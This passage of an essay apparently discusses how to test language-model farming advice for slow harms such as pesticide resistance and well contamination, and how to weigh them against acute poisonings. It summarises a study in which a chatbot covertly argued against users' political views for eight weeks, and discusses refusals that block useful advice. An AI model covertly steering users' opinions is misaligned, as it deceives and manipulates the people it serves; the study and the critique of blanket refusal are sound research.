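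Imagine a district of 100 equal farms that share one population of aphids, of which one in a million is resistant. The spray kills 90% of ordinary aphids on the farms that use it and none of the resistant ones. If a share f of the farms spray every generation, the ratio of resistant to ordinary aphids grows each time by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × f)

An aphid generation can take about ten days in warm weather, so the bad advice to spray every ten days would hit nearly every one. After ten generations, the results are:

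| Farms using the product | Resistant aphids |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 in a million |
| 50% | 0.04% |
| 75% | 7% |
| 90% | 94% |

One farm acting alone raises the number of resistant aphids by about 0.1 per million. Multiplying that by 90 farms gives fewer than 10 per million, but the true figure is 942,000. At that level the product hardly works for anybody, including the farmers who never asked the chatbot.

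Real resistance usually develops more slowly, because ordinary aphids fly in from elsewhere and resistant ones may breed less well. But the curve would still be steep, and a language model can push a district up it where separate advisers might not. If a hundred local dealers each have a favourite product, their customers use a mixture. A model that recommends the same product to everyone removes that variety. Its mistakes also all go in the same direction, whereas independent dealers' mistakes partly cancel out.

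Multiplying by N can also give too high a figure. Once a stream has lost all its mayflies, more insecticide can't kill any more of them. In either case, the tester should estimate the damage for the whole district with and without the model's advice:

extra harm = D(B + X) − D(B)

B is the pressure from all other sources, X is the pressure added by all the farmers who follow the model, and D is the damage at a given total pressure. When D is a straight line, this gives the same result as the simple formula.

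To find X, a tester could send questions from many simulated farms in one district and report how often the model recommends the same group of chemicals. The tester should again compare the result with local practice, since dealers may all be selling the same product already. Correlated advice can also be useful. A model could encourage a whole district to alternate between chemical groups, or to count the aphids before spraying, which farmers would find hard to arrange individually. But alternating may put more kinds of pesticide in the same well, so the tester would have to check both the water and the aphids.

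### Checking the estimates

The cheapest check is a panel of specialists from outside the team, who could estimate the harm from a sample of answers without seeing the test's results. The panel needs toxicologists and groundwater specialists as well as agronomists.

Simulations can check the middle of the chain, from the field to the water. A tester would feed the recommended sprays into a model of a real river basin, predict the concentration at several points, and compare it with measurements. The tester could also apply the method to past advice whose results are known. If the method gave the 1972 chlordecone instructions a low score, using only what scientists knew by then, that would be good evidence that the method is faulty.

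Developers can estimate N by sampling their own records. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with the chatbot Claude in one week of September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. The same method could count questions about spraying beside water. But rare questions need bigger samples, because 0.01% of 250,000 is only 25 conversations, and chance alone could move such a count by 40% in either direction.

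Early indicators can show within a season whether advice changes what farmers do. They include how many times farmers spray, how far from water they stay when spraying, and how much insecticide is in nearby streams after rain.

#### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez and colleagues have already run roughly this kind of test on political persuasion. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

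Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a finer scale combining three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, with an interval that just touched zero, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

One reason is that the message rarely came up. The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. The message was also weak when it did come up, with sentences naming the policy totaling a median of 54 words per covert conversation, against 212 in the open one. People whose earlier chats offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations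 as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Weekly surveys also showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

Multiplying the effect of an open conversation by the number of covert ones would have given a badly wrong estimate. An open conversation moved support by 21 points, and people in the covert group had two or three conversations on average, so the predicted shift would have been more than 40 points.

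The experiment shows that researchers can measure a slow effect of a chatbot, and that it can be much smaller than people feared. The effect may still be harmful. If the true shift is 1 point, it would change the minds of 100,000 people in a population of ten million, and Velez and colleagues note that effects of this size could matter in a close election. The instruction was also deliberately restrained, and a company willing to be noticed could have a larger effect. Unlike an argument, which people can forget, a persistent pesticide stays in the ground, so the result doesn't carry over to the well.

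#### A trial with farmers

A farming trial could use the same random assignment and weekly measurements. It should assign whole villages rather than individual farmers, because neighbours share water and pass on advice. Half the villages would get the chatbot's usual answers and the other half would get improved ones, so nobody would get worse advice than usual for the sake of research.

Suppose the number of sprays per season varies between farmers with a standard deviation of two, and the researchers want to detect a reduction of half a spray. If farmers behaved independently, the researchers would need about 256 farmers in each half of the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. But farmers in the same village tend to behave alike, so the trial needs more of them. With 20 farmers per village and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, each half needs about 38 villages, or 760 farmers.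 A company with millions of users could run a trial of this size.

Measuring the effect on health would take far longer than counting sprays, and an early result could mislead, as the first results on safer wells in Bangladesh probably did. A farming trial should therefore keep testing a sample of wells for decades after the counting ends.

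## Ranking slow harms against acute ones

A developer testing two versions of a model may find that one occasionally gets a farmer killed and the other contaminates many wells. To choose between them, it needs a rule for comparing acute harm with slow harm. It could measure all harm on one scale and add it up, give acute harm priority, or set a separate limit for each kind.

### Two models and three rules

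Suppose Model P (for poisonings) sometimes tells farmers to mix concentrate in a closed shed. Two farmers a year die as a result, each losing 40 years of life. Model C (for contamination) rarely makes that mistake, but it often tells farmers to rinse their tanks by the yard tap. Each year its answers cost 300,000 neighbours an average of 0.0005 DALY each, or about four hours of healthy life. Both models answer the same number of questions. These invented figures show the harm from one year's answers, without discounting:

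| | Model P | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Acute harm (DALYs) | 80 | 10 |
| Slow harm (DALYs) | 20 | 150 |
| Total | 100 | 160 |

The rules give three different verdicts:

| Rule | Model P | Model C | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scale of expected harm | 100 | 160 | P |
| Absolute priority for acute harm | 80 | 10 | C |
| Acute harm counts double | 180 | 170 | C |
| Limits of 50 for acute harm and 100 for slow harm | Fails on acute harm | Fails on slow harm | Neither |

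Model P ranks better if an acute DALY counts for less than about 1.86 slow DALYs, and Model C ranks better if it counts for more.

Giving acute harm absolute priority is hard to defend. Slow harm would then affect the ranking only when two models did exactly the same amount of acute harm, and real estimates are almost never equal. A change that cut Model C's acute harm from 10 DALYs to 9 would count as an improvement even if it raised the slow harm from 150 DALYs to 15,000.

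A single scale avoids that result, but it allows a gain in one place to offset deaths in another. Suppose an update to Model P removes all 20 DALYs of slow harm but makes the advice on mixing slightly worse, so that two more farmers die every five years. Those deaths add 16 DALYs a year, so the total falls from 100 to 96 and the developer can report progress.

Separate limits rule out such bargains, because no improvement in the advice on tanks can make up for too many poisonings. But they don't rank models that all fail. If the developer rejects both P and C and keeps an older model that causes 200 DALYs of each kind of harm, farmers and neighbours are worse off than with either. A developer that sets its own limits could also choose ones that its model already meets. A limit per answer would let the total harm grow indefinitely as more people use the model. A limit on the yearly total would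 prevent this, but it would get harder to meet as use grew, which may seem unfair to a popular product.

The best arrangement is probably to set separate limits for slow and acute harms when deciding whether to release a model, and to compare them on a single scale when deciding what to fix first or which of two failing models to keep. Anyone who gives acute harm extra weight on that scale needs a reason for it.

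### Reasons to put acute harm first

The most natural reason to rank acute harms higher is that each victim loses more. A poisoned farmer loses decades of life while a neighbour loses an afternoon, and on some theories of aggregation no number of lost afternoons is as bad as a death. But this reason favours grave losses, and slow harms can be grave too. Model C's 150 DALYs could also come from a 1-in-80,000 risk of early death for each of the 300,000 neighbours. Nearly four of them would then die on average, about twice as many people as Model P poisons. A developer that cares about the size of each loss should therefore sort harms by loss per victim, not by speed.

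Another reason is that the evidence for acute harm is firmer. A doctor can confirm a poisoning, while the estimate for the wells may rest on a disputed dose-response curve. But the estimate of 150 DALYs should already account for that uncertainty.

A better argument for discounting slow harms is that the largest estimates in a list are often too high. Suppose a developer estimates 200 slow harms that are all really 10 DALYs, and 95% of its estimates are right to within a factor of ten. The largest estimate will typically be over 200 DALYs by chance, and the developer will put that harm at the top of its list. The remedy is to move uncertain estimates towards the typical value before ranking them, and to check the ones at the top. This would lower some slow harms a lot and others hardly at all, whereas a fixed bonus for acute harms would put arsenic, which has decades of evidence behind it,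 at the same disadvantage as a guess about a new herbicide.

Responsibility is also clearer when a farmer follows bad advice and falls ill the same day. That clarity matters much more to a court deciding who should pay than to a developer deciding what to prevent, because a proper estimate of the model's harm already leaves out the harm that farmers would have done without it. The developer may still have a special duty to the farmer, who trusted its product and asked it for help. This is a decent reason to give acute harms some extra weight, but it applies only to users, and the person poisoned might be a hired hand who has never used a chatbot.

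Finally, acute harm leaves less time to step in. Once the farmer has breathed the fumes, the family may have minutes to get help. The neighbours who use the well have years, but that time helps them only if somebody knows about the contamination.

The ranking also depends on whether one considers a single victim or a whole series of them. If Model P's developer corrects the shed advice after the first death, that advice will have caused 40 DALYs. If nobody notices the contamination from Model C's advice for ten years, that advice will have caused 1,500 DALYs, some of them still to come. On those figures, an acute DALY would have to count for nearly 40 slow ones before the shed advice was more urgent for a test to find.

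### Reasons to put slow harm first

Irreversibility is a reason to worry about particular harms, but it doesn't separate slow harms from acute ones very well. Some slow harms are irreversible by the time anyone notices them. Chlordecone, for example, will stay in some Caribbean soils for centuries. But people in Bangladesh who switched to safer wells seem to have escaped much of the risk from arsenic. Acute harms can also be irreversible, as when a farmer dies in a shed.

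The victims of slow harm also didn't ask for the advice. Most people think it is worse to impose a risk on someone else than to accept one, and the neighbours had no say in where the farmer rinsed the tank. This argument would be stronger if the farmer had accepted the risk of being poisoned, but the false instructions about mixing concentrate concealed it. Still, the farmer had a label to read and could have asked someone else. The neighbours had neither chance, so giving the harm to them a little extra weight seems fair.

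A lost day of health is equally bad whether or not the person can name the cause. But the lack of complaints about slow harms is a reason for testers to spend more time on them, because complaints, news reports and lawsuits will expose many acute harms, like the sesame farmer's, even if the test misses them. A developer can accept that a poisoning is worse than a contaminated well and still spend most of its next month of testing on slow harms like the well.

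These arguments support modest adjustments in both directions, giving some extra weight to grave losses and some to harms that fall on people who never agreed to the risk. None of them supports ranking a harm as worse because of its speed alone.

### The value of waiting

An ordinary estimate of expected harm can understate irreversible harm by leaving out the lost chance to act on what people learn later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. Developers who wait can still build if the wilderness turns out to be worth little, but once they build, they can't restore it if it turns out to have been precious. Economists call the advantage of waiting "quasi-option value".

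For example, suppose a new insecticide is worth 10 units more to farmers each decade than the old one. There is a 30% chance that it is toxic to people. If so, it will do 50 units of harm once it is in the groundwater, whether farmers use it for one decade or two. Scientists will know by the end of the first decade. The expected results over two decades are:

| Plan | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
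| Use it in both decades | 20 − 0.3 × 50 | 5 |
| Never use it | | 0 |
| Wait a decade, then use it only if it is safe | 0.7 × 10 | 7 |

An analyst who compared only "use it" with "never use it" would approve the insecticide. Waiting is better than both, because it saves the farmers from a mistake they couldn't undo. This is true even for someone with no special dislike of risk.

Now suppose the same insecticide does its 50 units of harm at a rate of 25 per decade, and the harm ends when the spraying does. Farmers could use it straight away and stop after the first decade if it proves harmful. That plan is worth 10 − 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 10, or 9.5, which is better than waiting. The total harm from two decades of use is the same as before, but farmers can now avoid half of it by stopping when they learn of it.

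According to the OECD, waiting is worth something only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. The OECD also points out that the cost of a policy can be irreversible, as when people buy equipment that has only one use. Caution can destroy options too, because a smallholder who loses a crop as a result and has to sell the land may never get it back. A developer is in an easier position because it can change a default answer this month and change it back next year, whereas nobody can retrieve a pesticide that is already sinking towards the groundwater.

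The case for waiting depends on learning, which is the condition most likely to fail. Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whatever people decide. In Bangladesh in the 1970s, waiting another ten years would have taught nobody about arsenic, because nobody was testing for it. Waiting makes sense for a developer who also pays somebody to sample wells or run a study. When only use can reveal a harm, people will learn more from a small trial in a few villages than from a complete pause.

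A fatal poisoning is irreversible as well, but it is discovered quickly, so few other people will have died before the developer can respond. By the time the first patient falls ill from a persistent pesticide, a generation of harm may already be unavoidable. This is the best argument for giving some slow harms more weight than their expected DALYs. The argument applies to chlordecone in soil, but hardly at all to a pesticide that breaks down in a month.

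### Precaution and its victims

The precautionary principle is the usual answer to harm that nobody has yet proved. Governments adopted a mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which "lack of full scientific certainty" is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, which came from a 1998 meeting of scientists and activists, is much stronger. It calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

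The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything. Spraying a chemical carries a risk, but so does banning it, because insects then eat crops or spread malaria. The principle seems to offer a clear choice only because people look at one of the risks and forget the others. In Sunstein's view, people harmed by a precaution are victims too, though they are often harder to see. The rise in child mortality after the arsenic campaign in Bangladesh fits that description.

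The philosopher Daniel Steel offers a partial answer in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that precaution has to be consistent, so a version of the principle strict enough to forbid an activity must not also forbid the remedy. Someone who would stop farmers using a pesticide because it might cause cancer must take equally seriously the possibility that stopping will cause hunger. This keeps the principle from forbidding every option, but it requires comparing the two dangers, and the principle provides no figures for that.

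The mild version is enough to condemn the renewed use of chlordecone in 1981, given the warnings officials already had. For a test of a language model, it means the estimate should include slow harms even when the evidence is incomplete, with a probability attached to each. It doesn't justify counting those harms at their worst possible value or assuming that a refusal has no downside.

Sunstein's objection also applies to putting acute harm first. A farmer choking in a shed is easy to picture. If a developer made its model recommend a less poisonous but far more persistent product, it would protect the farmer but leave the neighbours worse off, and a test of acute harm would show only the benefit to the farmer.

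### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), which describes how the company's models should behave, came close to ranking acute harms above slow ones. Its section on risky situations told the model to try to prevent "imminent real-world harm" and to avoid advice that could cause "immediate physical harm to an individual". It had no matching section for harm that comes later or falls on many people.

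In one of its examples, a user on a video call leaves a pan on a lit stove and walks away. Under the rule, the model should say nothing until black smoke appears, because an earlier warning would be premature. Waiting is sensible in a kitchen, where smoke gives people time to act, but a contaminated well may give no such signal until it is too late to prevent much of the harm.

In another example, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, whose product kills slowly. The right response is a structured plan that mentions the industry's heavy regulation. Opening with the ethical problems of selling tobacco counts as a violation. OpenAI wanted to avoid lectures, and most people starting a tobacco company already know that smoking is harmful. The farmer, by contrast, may not know where the rinse water goes.

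The same document covered reversibility and third parties, but mostly in relation to the model's own actions, such as deleting files or sending email. The model was supposed to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and to prefer approaches that cause little disruption "to the user, as well as non-users". If those two instructions also applied to advice, they would closely fit the case of the neighbours' well.

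OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new version has five core values, one of which is minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means respecting firm safety boundaries and "accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions". Another value, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Contamination of a well is a foreseeable consequence of rinsing a tank beside it, and it affects the neighbours, so this wording covers slow harm more easily than "imminent" did. It is less clear whether giving advice counts as one of the model's actions.

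Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that the list of absolute prohibitions had not changed, but the general rule about controlling side effects had moved from the highest level of authority, which nobody can override, to a level that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. The change is a problem for slow harms because the farmer could waive a protection that the neighbours depend on.

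Under the revised text that Mowshowitz quotes, the model should also consider how a user might respond to "overlooked consequences". The model can raise these consequences and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't decide for them. This approach suits the farmer's case because most people would presumably rather not poison their neighbours, and a farmer who learns where the water goes will often choose another place to rinse.

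The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is closer to a single scale. It lists factors for Claude to weigh, including how severe and reversible a harm would be, how many people it would affect, and whether it falls only on people who consented to the risk. The company's 2025 account of how it assesses harms adds how long they last. These are the right factors to consider for the well. Neither document gives them numerical weights, so two careful readers could still disagree about Models P and C.

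All of these documents describe how a company wants its models to behave. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully behave as the new version describes, and only a test can show how a model handles the farmer's question.

### A better answer instead of a refusal

A serious harm doesn't always call for a drastic response. A model should refuse to help someone make nerve gas, because almost any useful answer would be dangerous. The farmer's question about the tank has a good answer, which is to rinse it in the field, far from the well, and spray the rinse water onto the crop as the label allows. Bad advice about tanks may do more total harm than many things a model refuses to discuss, but the developer can fix it by changing a sentence.

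Refusing to answer would often do less good than giving better advice. Suppose the farmers in a district rinse their tanks so carelessly that their neighbours lose 400 DALYs a year, and Model C's advice raises this to 550. If the model refuses to answer, the farmers go back to their old habits and the figure returns to 400. If it gives better advice, and the farmers who caused 30% of the original harm follow it, the figure falls to 280. A test that treats every refusal as a success would miss the further 120 DALYs that better advice would prevent.

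OpenAI has moved some of its training in this direction. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes training a model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, and reports that this improved both safety and helpfulness compared with training it to refuse. The method is for questions whose purpose is unclear. For example, somebody who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework could be planning a display or building a bomb. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about slow harm. But the usual reason for refusing is that the user might be malicious, and that reason doesn't apply to the farmer, whom nobody suspects of wanting to contaminate a well.

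A model's default answer, given without special instructions from the user, matters most because farmers who don't know that groundwater is at risk won't ask how to protect it. A better plan helps them more than a bad plan with a warning at the end. OpenAI marks a similar response as a failure in an example where a user asks whether they are chopping vegetables correctly. The model should point out that their grip on the knife looks loose, rather than tell them that they will hurt themselves or only advise them to consult a professional.

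Sometimes a model's best default is to ask a question before giving advice. Asking a farmer whether there is a well or stream nearby is worth the delay if the answer would change the advice. Otherwise, the model should give advice that is safe in either case. OpenAI tells its models to avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions", and a farmer in a hurry would also want them to.

Acute harm often calls for the same treatment. The model can correct the shed advice by telling the farmer to mix the concentrate outdoors, with gloves, at the strength on the label. Both kinds of harm sometimes call for refusal, but the refusal should usually be narrow. If a product lasts for centuries in soil however carefully farmers apply it, the model should decline to recommend it and still help with the weevils. If a farmer wants to pour leftover concentrate down a disused well, the model should refuse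 to help with that and tell the farmer where to take the concentrate instead.
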